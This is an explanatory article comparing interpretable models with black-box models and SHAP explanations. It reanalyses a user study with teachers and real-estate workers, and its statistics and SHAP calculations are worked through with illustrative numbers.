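# Do interpretable models explain better than black boxes? What experiments with people show

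## What is compared, and how understanding is measured

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer works out from past examples. Each example, such as a pupil, a house or a loan applicant, is a row in a table. The columns are its *features*, for example a pupil's absences or a house's floor area. Given the features of a new example, the model produces a *prediction*, which may be a number (a sale price) or a class ("will fail" or "will pass"). Schools, banks, hospitals and courts use such models to help people make decisions, and those people often need some idea of why the model made its prediction.

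How easily they can get one seems to depend on the kind of model. Suppose a school wants to predict which pupils will fail their final year from three features: classes failed in the past, days absent, and weekly hours of study. (The numbers that follow are made up.)

A *decision tree* is a chain of yes-or-no tests that anyone can follow by hand. For example, a tree might predict that a pupil will pass if they have never failed a class. If they have failed one before, it predicts a fail if they have missed more than ten days and a pass otherwise.

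A *linear formula* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Here the score might be 0.3 × past failures + 0.02 × days absent − 0.05 × hours of study, and the formula predicts a fail if the score is above 0.5. A pupil with one past failure, 20 days absent and two hours of study scores 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, so the formula predicts a fail. The weights also show that each extra day of absence adds 0.02 to the score.

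A *random forest* consists of many trees, say 500. The training procedure grows each tree from a different random sample of past pupils and considers only some of the features at each test. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees, so if 340 of them predict "fail", the forest predicts "fail". A patient reader could follow any single tree, but nobody can keep track of 500, many with dozens of branches, and say what about this pupil decided the vote.

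The tree and the formula are *interpretable models*, whose workings a person can read directly. The forest is a *black-box model*, which is too complex to read this way. Boosted trees and neural networks are also black boxes. Boosted trees add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and neural networks pass the features through many layers of weighted sums.

The distinction between interpretable models and black boxes is not sharp. Practitioners generally accept rule lists, trees and linear models as interpretable, according to *It’s Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022), but this ignores size, so even a tree with a thousand branches would count. "Black box" can also mean a model that a company keeps secret, however simple it is, but the experiments with people concern complexity rather than secrecy.

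### The words, and what they stand for

Researchers define "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Bell and colleagues use "interpretable" as a label for a class of models, and "explainability" for the extent to which someone can accurately predict and understand a model's output. Explainability in this sense depends on the person as well as the model, and researchers have to measure it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, treat the two words as synonyms and count a model as interpretable when a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. By that definition, a random forest could be interpretable and a sprawling decision tree might not be. Bell and colleagues would always class the tree as interpretable and the forest as not, but the tree may still prove less explainable. Their terms are more useful here because they leave open whether interpretable models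 are easier to understand.

A black box can be given a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method computes after training. The best-known tool, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. This is a *local explanation* because it explains a single prediction, such as why the model expects a particular pupil to fail. A *global explanation* describes how the model behaves over all cases, for instance by ranking the features by importance.

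### Two claims about accuracy

Many people believe that a model must become less explainable to become more accurate. They reason that a short formula can express only a few patterns, so if pupils fail for reasons that combine in complicated ways, a more flexible model will pick up what the formula misses. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) make the usual claim in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, that models have gained predictive power by becoming less transparent. Someone who holds this view and needs the best predictions will choose the black box and add post-hoc explanations to it.

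The best-known opponent of the idea that models must trade accuracy for interpretability is the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls it a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Her claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, the kind that fits in a table. She argues that with such data, the differences between complex and simple models are often insignificant once the data is properly prepared. She grants that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech.

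One of Rudin's cases is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. She compares it with a list of three rules that an algorithm learned from Florida data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports similar error rates for the two on data from Broward County. In a project on electrical failures in New York City, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data, and fixing those faults improved accuracy much more.

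Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results, though she presents it as a conjecture. With a finite dataset, many models usually come close to the best accuracy, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Finding it can take a lot of computation and a lot of work from an expert, who has to decide what "simple" should mean in the field, but she thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions. One policy she suggests is a ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes uses wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

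Most of these cases come from Rudin's own projects, so broader comparisons matter. Much of the newer evidence concerns *additive models*, which replace each weight in a linear formula with a curve. The prediction is a constant plus one curve's value for each feature, and a reader can inspect the curves one at a time. A popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), also allows some terms for pairs of features. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a benchmark on income, heart disease and card fraud in which the EBM equals or slightly beats both a random forest and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees. The benchmark covers only three datasets, and its figures come from the documentation of the software package that supplies the EBM.

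A larger test, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), ranks methods on a public leaderboard using 51 real-world datasets picked by hand from 1,053. The ranking uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recent state of the ranking. After tuning, the boosted-tree method LightGBM scores 1,368, the EBM 1,220, the random forest 1,138 and linear models 949. The EBM, an interpretable model, therefore outranks the random forest, a classic black box. It loses to LightGBM on about seven datasets in ten, but Elo counts wins and reflects little about their size, and the two are fairly close by the leaderboard's measure of distance from the best result. The newest black boxes are large neural networks that their developers trained in advance on many other tables. The best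 of them reach about 1,950, which implies that they beat the EBM nearly every time.

Rudin wrote before those networks existed. Her claim seems sound for many tabular datasets and many older black boxes, but weaker as a general rule about the best models now available. A school would have to compare the candidate models on its own data.

The two camps disagree about accuracy, but Bell and colleagues pointed out that both assume a model's class determines how well people understand it. One camp gives up understanding to gain accuracy, and the other sees no need to. Both expect a teacher to understand a tree better than a forest. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already asked whether all the models defined as interpretable are equally so, and complained that researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. When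 Bell and colleagues tested the camps' shared assumption with people who work in education and real estate, they found no significant difference in explainability between interpretable and black-box models.

Rudin's position does not depend on that assumption alone. She says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and varies by field. Her case also rests on faithfulness, because an interpretable model is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the black box. Tests of understanding do not address that point. But she also recommends small models because, she says, people can handle only about seven items at once, and experiments can test that claim about readers.

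### Measuring what people understand

The most direct test of understanding is *forward simulation*. Participants see an input and any information the researchers provide about the model, then predict the model's output. Participants are scored on how well their predictions match that output, whether or not it is correct.

Asking participants to predict a model's output can overstate how well they understand the model. Some explanations include the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees one for the case being tested can copy the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explain some cases and test on others. They also point out that a participant may do well by guessing the truth, since a decent model is usually right. An experienced teacher could predict the model's output this way without having learned anything about the model. To address this, Hase and Bansal balance the test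 between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. When there are only two possible outputs, random guessing scores 50% on average, so a score of 60% is only 10 percentage points above chance.

In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees an input with the model's prediction and says what the model would predict if the input were changed. For example, the participant sees the pupil with 20 days absent and the prediction "fail", and says what the model would predict if the pupil had missed only five. (Both the tree and the formula above would switch to "pass".) Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed the task in reverse, asking participants what would have to change to get a desired output. Hase and Bansal turned it around because such open-ended answers are hard to collect in quantity. Both versions are close to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know.

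Researchers also ask participants to name the most important feature. The answer can depend on whether the question is local (about one pupil) or global (about all pupils). In the formula above, absences add 0.4 to the pupil's score and the past failure adds 0.3, so absences matter most for this pupil. Over the whole school, past failures might matter more. A participant who answers the local question when the researcher meant the global one will seem to misunderstand the model even if they understand it.

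Other tests measure what people can do with their understanding, since someone could simulate a model perfectly and still accept all its wrong outputs. In one such test, researchers present a faulty model and record who notices the fault. Rudin mentions a real example, a neural network for chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which reflects the equipment used and not the patient's health. Another test measures decision accuracy. The participant sees the model's output and makes the final decision, which is scored against the correct answer. The result can then be compared with the accuracy of the person alone and the model alone. A good study also looks separately at the cases where the model is wrong, to measure *over-reliance*, which means following a wrong output.

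Finally, researchers can ask participants how well they think they understand a system. Bell and colleagues had participants rate eight statements on a five-point scale. Five statements concerned how well they felt they understood the system, and three concerned how confusing they found it. Such ratings are easy to collect, and they matter if the concern is that people will refuse to use a tool that confuses them, but they are weak evidence of understanding. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to raise people's sense of understanding, while the effect on tested understanding is mixed. They classified 25 of the papers as testing understanding objectively, 22 as asking for ratings, and only nine as doing both. Twenty papers measured the joint performance of people and models on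 decisions, and 15 measured the detection of undesired behavior.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted such evaluations into three levels by how close they are to real use. *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users on the real task, for example doctors who diagnose patients with the model's help. It is slow and expensive, but it directly tests whether the model helps people do that task. *Human-grounded* evaluation keeps the people but simplifies the task, as when volunteers on the internet do forward simulation. This is a *proxy task*, which tests understanding of the model instead of the decision the model is meant to support, so its results are only informative to the extent that the two are linked. *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as the number of branches in a tree, and treats a tree with fewer branches as more interpretable.

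Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations in the field involve human subjects. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in more than 700,000 training runs, using sparsity and tree size as proxies for human judgment. There was probably no practical alternative for a comparison of accuracy on that scale. But Doshi-Velez and Kim say such proxies are most suitable once experiments with people have shown that the class of models being evaluated is easier to understand.

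## A direct comparison with teachers and real-estate workers

Bell and colleagues wanted to tell practitioners how much accuracy they would lose for a given gain in explainability. To do this, they had to measure how well people who might use the models at work could understand them. They built models for two public-policy problems, one about pupils and one about houses, and ran the same survey for each.

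### Two problems and four displays

The education data come from secondary schools in Portugal and contain 1,044 records with 33 features. The models predict whether a pupil will fail, defined as a final grade of 10 or less out of 20. In the hypothetical scenario, a school can offer special tutoring to a quarter of its pupils and chooses those with the highest predicted risk.

The housing data describe 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, using 20 features. The models predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. A tax office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses uses the predictions to decide where to send its assessors. Zip codes were the most important features in the first models, but Bell and colleagues removed them because participants from elsewhere would not have known what they meant and because they correlate strongly with race.

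They recruited 168 people in the United States for each survey through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. The first group worked in primary or secondary education and so resembled the people who would use the school's model. The second group worked in real-estate rental and leasing, a less close match to the job of a tax assessor. The results cover 160 people in each group.

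A participant could meet any of four displays:

- a random forest with no further explanation;
- the same kind of forest with a SHAP diagram for the pupil or house in question;
- a decision tree, drawn as a diagram;
- a linear formula with its weights and the cut-off score.

All four came with an overview of the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the importance of each feature to the model as a whole. In the education survey, the screens for the forest without SHAP also shaded each row of the pupil's profile, darker for more important features, and the instructions explained the shading. Because even the forest without SHAP had a global explanation, the experiment measured what a tree diagram, a formula or a SHAP diagram adds to a ranking of the features, not what it adds to an unexplained black box.

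Each participant saw one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. For each model, they first predicted its output from the profile of a pupil or house (forward simulation). They then saw a different profile with the model's output and picked the most important feature from five choices. Finally, they rated the eight statements on understanding and confusion. The questions took about nine minutes on average in education and ten in housing, or roughly five minutes per model.

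Each person therefore gave only one answer per task for each model. Bell and colleagues also used only four profiles, which is weak evidence about pupils or houses in general. If one of the four was unusually easy to judge, it could raise the scores a lot, and the usual margins of error would not reflect this because they are based on the number of participants.

### Predicting the model's output

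Bell and colleagues found that, on average, participants predicted the output about as well with the black boxes as with the interpretable models, with no significant difference in either field. How well they predicted did vary among the four displays, though, and the displays ranked differently in each field.

Bell and colleagues compared the other three displays with the tree. In education, people did best with the bare black box, somewhat worse with the tree, and worse again with SHAP and the formula, but none of the other displays differed significantly from the tree (p-values between 0.10 and 0.19). In housing, people did best with SHAP, though its lead over the tree could be chance (p = 0.09). They did clearly worse with the formula (p = 0.002) and the bare black box (p < 0.001) than with the tree.

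The last result seems to conflict with the paper's summary, which says that black boxes "both with and without SHAP" performed best on both tasks in both fields. In housing, the black box without SHAP trailed the tree by more than any other display on this task. The average for black boxes hides this because it includes the SHAP version, which did well. If the version without SHAP had been the only black box tested, the housing result would probably have favored the interpretable models.

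Teachers who saw only a ranking of features guessed the model's output well, even though the ranking gives no thresholds and does not say how the features combine. It may seem odd that a ranking could match a tree or a formula here, because a participant who followed the tree's branches, or worked out the formula's weighted total and compared it with the cut-off, would get the output right every time.

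They probably could because pupils' results are predictable. The most important feature in the education models was what the survey called the first-year grade. It appears to be a grade from earlier in the same school year. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* page, which distributes the data, the file contains grades for three periods, and the final grade correlates strongly with the two earlier ones. A teacher who sees a poor early grade will expect the pupil to fail, and the forest, which was right for 87% of pupils, will usually predict the same. Hase and Bansal's balanced tests would guard against this, but Bell and colleagues describe their profiles only as random.

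Bell and colleagues mention a related problem. The features for absences and past failures included data from the period whose result the models were meant to predict, which a real school would not have in advance. They considered this harmless because it helped both classes of model equally. That is fair for accuracy, but the extra information also makes the outputs easier to guess without understanding the model, which matters more for a study of explainability.

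The formula did poorly, possibly because many people did not do the arithmetic. Bell and colleagues prefer the explanation that a formula describes the model as a whole, while the task concerned a single case. The two explanations may be nearly the same, since the weights show at a glance which features matter overall, but applying them to one house takes arithmetic, and participants had a few minutes and nothing at stake.

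### Why SHAP helped in one field and not the other

Adding SHAP to the black box seems to have made predictions worse in education and better in housing. Bell and colleagues did not report a direct test of SHAP against no SHAP. But in both fields the tree's result fell between those of the two versions, and a rough calculation from the printed statistics suggests that the difference between the versions is larger than chance would usually produce.

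The ratings follow the same pattern. In education, people found the bare black box less confusing than the tree, but felt they understood the tree better than the SHAP version. In housing, they found the SHAP version less confusing than the tree and felt they understood it better. The bare black box did not differ significantly from the tree on either scale there.

Bell and colleagues conclude that local explanations are most useful when they differ substantially from the global one. This is plausible. If one feature dominates every prediction, as the earlier grade seems to in education, a SHAP diagram for a particular pupil mostly repeats the global ranking of features and gives the reader more to look at. The diagram is more useful when some features raise the prediction and others lower it, as may happen for a large house of poor quality, because it shows their net effect and the ranking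 does not.

But the experiment did not test this. A test would require cases where the local and global explanations agree and cases where they disagree, with participants randomly assigned to see SHAP or not for each. The two surveys also differed in their participants, features and profiles, and any of these could explain the reversal. Bell and colleagues also report that the top feature in the SHAP diagram was almost always the top feature overall, so the study contained few cases of clear disagreement.

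### Naming the most important feature

For the second task, Bell and colleagues published how many people gave each answer. In education, the first-year grade was the right answer for every model. In housing, the black boxes and the formula pointed to "house grade", a rating of the building, while answers for the tree were split.

| Display | Education: chose first-year grade | Housing: chose house grade | Housing: chose living area |
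|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Black box with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) | 9 of 88 (10%) |
| Linear formula | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) | 5 of 84 (6%) |
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) | 30 of 76 (39%) |

In education, 147 of 160 people were right with a black box and 137 of 160 with an interpretable model. The difference comes from the tree. People did about as well with the formula as with SHAP in both fields, and better than with the bare black box. Whether a model is interpretable is thus a poor guide to how well people did, since interpretable models were at or near both the best and the worst displays for the task.

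The overview gave the importance of every feature, so participants could have looked up the answer there. Many of those who saw a tree seem to have looked at the diagram instead. Bell and colleagues report that people tended to choose the feature at the root, where the first test is, or a feature from one of the end nodes, even when the overview indicated a different one. In education, 16 of the 18 people who got the tree wrong chose the mother's education or the quality of family relationships. In housing, 24 people chose the size of the house above ground, while 30 chose living area and 20 chose house grade.

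The root is a sensible guess, because the training procedure normally puts the most informative single test there. The evidence about end nodes is weaker, because a tree has so many that a large share of wrong answers will match one by chance, and the counts do not show why anyone chose a feature. The housing question was also harder than the education one. Living area and size above ground are nearly the same in many houses, so a participant who hesitated between them had not necessarily misread the tree.

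The question's wording also caused trouble. Participants saw one pupil or house with the model's output, but were asked which feature mattered most to the model overall. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people answered for the case in front of them instead, and think the scores are therefore too low. Their paper's description of the method says the task concerns the model overall, but a caption describes it as finding the feature that contributed most to "that output". SHAP users could make this mistake and still be marked correct, because the top feature in their local diagram was nearly always the right global answer. Part of SHAP's good score may therefore reflect the choice of cases.

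### What "no significant difference" can support

The main finding was that the two classes did not differ significantly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) overstates this when it describes the study as demonstrating that interpretable models have no inherent superiority in explainability. Bell and colleagues encourage this reading by shortening the result to "no difference" in their discussion. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) estimates that around half of research papers make the same mistake of reporting a non-significant result as the absence of an effect.

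A non-significant result can mean that any difference is too small to matter, or that the study was too small to detect a difference that matters. Telling which applies here requires the size of the difference and its margin of error. Bell and colleagues' table of tests gives neither, but a reader can reconstruct both.

Each participant answered once with a black box and once with an interpretable model, so Bell and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The test uses only the *discordant pairs*, the people who were right with one model and wrong with the other, because people who were right both times or wrong both times do not show which model was easier. If the two classes of model were equally easy, the discordant pairs should split about evenly. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

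For predicting the output, the printed test statistic is 13 and the p-value is 0.296. The 13 cannot be the chi-square value that some versions of the test produce, because that would give a p-value well below 0.001. But the exact version in statsmodels, a package for statistics in the programming language Python, reports the smaller of the two discordant counts. If 13 is that count, the other must be 20, since a split of 13 to 20 gives a p-value of 0.296. By this reconstruction, 20 people were right only with the black box and 13 only with the interpretable model. (The statistic does not reveal which way round the counts go. The direction comes from Bell and colleagues' account, in which people did better with black boxes.)

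The same method works for naming the top feature in education, where we can check it against published counts. The printed figures, 9 and 0.087, fit a split of 9 to 19, a difference of 10 people. The counts in the table above also differ by 10 (147 against 137), so this reading of the test is probably right.

A split of 20 to 13 among 160 people puts the black boxes ahead by 4.4 percentage points, give or take about 7, so the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 3 points for interpretable models to one of about 11 points for black boxes. For naming the top feature in education, the lead is about 6 points, give or take slightly more than 6, so it narrowly misses significance. Using the exact McNemar test made significance a little harder to reach. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found this version overly cautious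 and advised against it. The mid-p version they prefer would lower the p-value from 0.087 to about 0.06.

To claim that two things are practically equal, researchers need a different procedure, the equivalence test, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*. Researchers first decide which differences are too small to matter, for example those below 5 points in either direction. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference, and conclude that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside those limits. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

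For predicting the output, the reconstructed 90% interval runs from about 1.5 points in favor of interpretable models to about 10 points in favor of black boxes. The result is inconclusive by the standard that the whole interval must lie within 5 points either way. Even if the true difference were zero, a study with a similar rate of discordant pairs would need roughly 700 participants to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

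The interval is lopsided, though. Most people expected interpretable models to be easier to understand, but if they had been easier by 10 points, a result like this one would have been very unlikely. The study is therefore evidence against a large advantage for interpretable models, at least for these displays and these few cases. It leaves open whether black boxes did somewhat better.

The table gives the same two figures, 13 and 0.296, for predicting the output in education and in housing. This may be a coincidence, since the comparisons between displays are compatible with a small black-box lead in both fields, or it may be a copying error, in which case one of the two results is unknown.

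The housing figures for the top feature have a more serious problem. The printed test result, 14 and 0.108, fits a split of 14 to 25, which is a difference of 11 people. But according to the response counts, 120 of 160 people chose house grade with a black box. With the interpretable models, 71 people chose it for the formula. For the tree, the most popular answer was living area, with 30 people. Even if that was the right answer, the total for the interpretable models is at most 101, so the difference is at least 19.

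A difference of 19 would be significant unless seven or fewer people were wrong with both models, and we would expect about 15 if the errors were unrelated. If house grade was also the right answer for the tree, the difference rises to 29, which would be significant however the errors overlapped. Either the counts or the test must be wrong, or the test used answers scored differently. Bell and colleagues published their anonymized data, so rerunning the test could settle this. If the counts are right, black boxes did significantly better on this task in housing, and the headline is wrong there.

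The ratings contradict the headline finding more plainly. In Bell and colleagues' table, participants rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing than the black boxes in both education (p = 0.004) and housing (p < 0.001). In housing, they also felt they understood the interpretable models less well (p = 0.014). Yet the paper's discussion section states that there was no difference on any of the four measures, which were the two tasks and the two ratings.

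### Does confusion explain the errors?

Bell and colleagues suspect that the interpretable models did no better because their displays caused *information overload*, which means that people perform worse when given more material than they can process. To test this, they split participants by how confusing they had found each system. Scores of 4 or more out of 5 counted as confused and 2.5 or less as not confused, and they left out everyone in between. Across both surveys, participants were confused in about a third of cases.

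In education, the share of participants who were confused varied greatly with the display. It was 20% for the bare black box (14 of 69), 27% for the tree (22 of 83), 38% for SHAP (35 of 91) and 53% for the formula (41 of 77). Confused participants were much worse at predicting the output, except those who saw the bare black box, who did well anyway. Those who were not confused did best, and Bell and colleagues take this to support the claim that extra information helps people as long as it does not confuse them.

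The teachers were randomly assigned to displays, so the differences between the shares are informative. The formula did confuse more of these teachers than the bare black box did. But it does not follow that the confusion led to errors, for two reasons.

People rated their confusion after the tasks, so struggling to work out an answer could have led them to call the system confusing. Something else, such as tiredness or weak arithmetic, could also have caused both the struggle and the rating.

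The split also undoes the random assignment. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why dividing participants by something measured after the treatment can bias a comparison in any direction and by any amount. At the start, the teachers who saw the formula resembled those who saw the bare black box. But only 14 of the 77 who saw the formula ended up in the not-confused group, compared with 32 of the 69 who saw the bare black box. Those 14 were probably unusually comfortable with numbers. If they predicted the output well, that may be why, and the formula may not have helped them at all. Montgomery and colleagues found that in about a quarter of 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals, researchers had dropped or divided participants based on something measured after the treatment.

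The groups are also small, and information overload fits the results in only one of the two fields. In education, people did best at forward simulation with the bare black box, the display with the least information. In housing, they did much worse with it than with the tree, and adding a SHAP diagram was associated with better predictions. If too much information were the main problem, people should have done well with the bare black box in both fields. A better test would vary the amount of information within one kind of display, or measure people's skill with numbers before they see any model.

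Bell and colleagues say that qualitative research would help explain the confusion their participants reported. They note that they studied only two fields, that the teachers had no connection to the pupils in the profiles, and that proxy tasks may not reflect how well people make real decisions with a model. They also say they are not recommending black boxes for every purpose.

### The accuracy of the models people saw

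Bell and colleagues also consider accuracy alongside these results, and suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, particularly when accuracy means doing well with limited resources. They measure this with *precision at 25%*, the share of pupils who really would fail among the quarter that the model rates most at risk. If the school tutors that quarter, a precision of 0.70 means that 70 of every 100 tutoring places go to pupils who need them.

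They trained seven models for each problem, but participants saw only the random forest, the tree and one linear regression.

| Model | Shown to participants? | Education: accuracy | Education: precision at 25% | Housing: accuracy | Housing: precision at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Linear regression | Yes | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
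| XGBoost | No | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

On overall accuracy, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by about one point in both fields. This agrees with Rudin's view that the choice of model often matters little for data in tables. On precision at 25%, the best interpretable model in education tied with the best black box. These were logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and XGBoost. The evidence for black boxes therefore comes mainly from housing, where the best black box led the best interpretable model by 7 points on that measure.

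That lead belongs to XGBoost, which no participant saw. Participants saw the forest, which had a precision of 0.78, the same as the tree. In education, the forest tied with the linear regression at 0.70. So the black box in the survey did not beat the better of the two interpretable models in either field on the measure that Bell and colleagues consider most relevant to policy. People might have understood XGBoost just as well as the forest, since a ranking of features and a SHAP diagram look much the same for any black box. But the study did not test that, so it did not show that any model was both clearly more accurate than the interpretable models and at least as easy for people to understand.

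## How SHAP explains one prediction, and when that differs from the whole model

In Bell and colleagues' surveys, adding a SHAP diagram to a black box seemed to help people predict its output in the housing survey but hinder them in the education survey. The researchers suggested that a local explanation is most useful when it differs from the global one. How often the two differ depends on how SHAP divides a prediction among the features. A formula with two features can illustrate this division.

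### Dividing up a prediction

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, with this made-up formula:

price = 300 + 2 × area + 200 × waterfront

Area is in square meters, and waterfront is 1 for a house on the water and 0 otherwise. The average area is 150 m², and 1% of houses are on the waterfront. The two features are independent, so waterfront houses are no larger or smaller on average than the rest. The average prediction is 300 + 2 × 150 + 200 × 0.01 = 602.

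For a waterfront house of 160 m², the formula gives 300 + 320 + 200 = 820, which is 218 above the average. SHAP splits this 218 between area and waterfront.

The calculation needs a number for every set of features that someone might know about the house. The *value* of a set is the model's average prediction when the known features have this house's values and the others vary as they do across all houses. With two features there are four sets:

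- neither feature known: 602
- only the area known: 300 + 320 + 2 = 622
- only the waterfront known: 300 + 300 + 200 = 800
- both known: 820

A feature's contribution is the change in value when it becomes known. If we learn the area first, the value rises by 20, from 602 to 622, and learning about the waterfront then adds 198. The changes are the same if we learn about the waterfront first, so area gets a SHAP value of +20 and waterfront gets +198.

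The order makes no difference here because the formula adds the two effects. It matters when one feature's effect depends on another, as in the school's decision tree, which predicts that a pupil will fail only if they have failed a class before and have missed more than ten days. If 20% of pupils have failed a class, half have missed more than ten days, and the two are independent, the average prediction is 0.1, counting "fail" as 1 and "pass" as 0.

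For a pupil with both problems, the prediction is 1. If we learn of the past failure first, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the absences add the other 0.5. If we learn of the absences first, the value rises to 0.2, and the past failure adds 0.8. SHAP averages over both orders, so the past failure gets (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6 and the absences get (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3.

This averaging comes from game theory, where it is a way to share out what a group has earned together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare the features to employees whose company makes a different profit depending on who comes to work. Shapley's formula gives the share of feature *i*:

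φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. Here |S| is the number of features in S, *d* is the total number of features, and v(S) is the value of the set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The second bracket is the contribution of *i* when it joins S. With two features, the fraction is always ½, which gives the simple averages above.

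The number of sets doubles with each added feature. With 33 features, as in the education data, there are more than eight billion. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a sample of the sets, which adds some error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) describes a much faster method for trees and forests that needs no sampling.

In any one order, the contributions add up to the full distance from the average prediction to the actual one, so their averages do too. SHAP values therefore always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, in this case 20 + 198 = 218. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, call this property *local accuracy*. (The starting point is the average prediction of 602, not the formula's constant of 300. The paper gives the constant as the starting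 point for linear models, which is right only if the features have been shifted so that their averages are zero.)

Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley's formula combines local accuracy with two other properties. The first is that a missing feature gets no credit. The second, *consistency*, is that a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are known.

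An older shortcut for trees lacks consistency because it uses only the order in which the tree runs its tests. For the pupil above, it would give 0.4 to the past failure and 0.5 to the absences, reversing SHAP's ranking. Lundberg and colleagues showed that this shortcut gives too little credit to tests near the root.

### When the local ranking reverses the global one

To measure a feature's global importance, researchers usually compute its SHAP value for every case, ignore the signs and take the average. In the housing formula, the SHAP value of area is 2 × (area − 150). If houses differ from the mean of 150 m² by 40 m² on average, the global importance of area is 80. The SHAP value of waterfront is +198 for the 1% of houses on the waterfront and −2 for the other 99%, so its global importance is 0.01 × 198 + 0.99 × 2, or about 4.

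| | Area | Waterfront |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the formula | 2 | 200 |
| Global importance | 80 | about 4 |
| SHAP values, 160 m² waterfront house | +20 | +198 |
| SHAP values, 200 m² inland house | +100 | −2 |

Area is about 20 times as important as waterfront over all houses, but for the 160 m² waterfront house, waterfront is about ten times as important as area. The 200 m² inland house has a predicted price of 700, which is 98 above the average, and its features rank in the same order as they do over all houses. An owner of this house who already knew the global ranking would learn little from the order of the bars in a SHAP diagram, though the diagram would also show the size and direction of each effect.

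The ranking reverses only for waterfront houses, apart from inland houses of almost exactly average size, whose SHAP values are both close to zero. The global ranking therefore works well for nearly every house but very poorly for the few on the waterfront. An experiment can easily miss those houses. Bell and colleagues used only four profiles, and four houses drawn at random from this example would have a 96% chance of including none on the waterfront.

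Real models can behave the same way. Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict deaths among 14,407 people from 79 features. They looked at individuals' SHAP values and found risk factors that were rare but had a large effect on the predictions for the people who had them. A ranking by average importance would place such factors low.

The housing formula is very easy to read, but it doesn't directly show which feature matters most, either overall or for one house. Area matters most overall because houses differ by many square meters, but a reader who compares the weights may pick waterfront, since its weight is 200 and area's is 2 per square meter. A reader who knows the global ranking may wrongly conclude that area explains the high price of the 160 m² house. Both answers depend on the averages and spread of the data, which the formula doesn't contain. Even people who can read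 the whole model may therefore need a local explanation.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

To find the value of a set of features, SHAP has to fill in values for the features outside it. There are several ways to do this, and the choice can change which feature ranks first.

For example, the school's linear formula gave a pupil with one past failure, 20 days absent and two hours of weekly study a score of 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.6, which suggests that absences mattered most. But Chen and colleagues point out that multiplying each weight by the feature's value implicitly compares the pupil with one whose features are all zero. Suppose the average pupil has 0.2 past failures, 14 days absent and three hours of study. Compared with that average, the past failure adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, the absences add 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, and the study time adds 0.05. The past failure now matters most, and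 study time raises the score instead of lowering it, because this pupil studies less than average.

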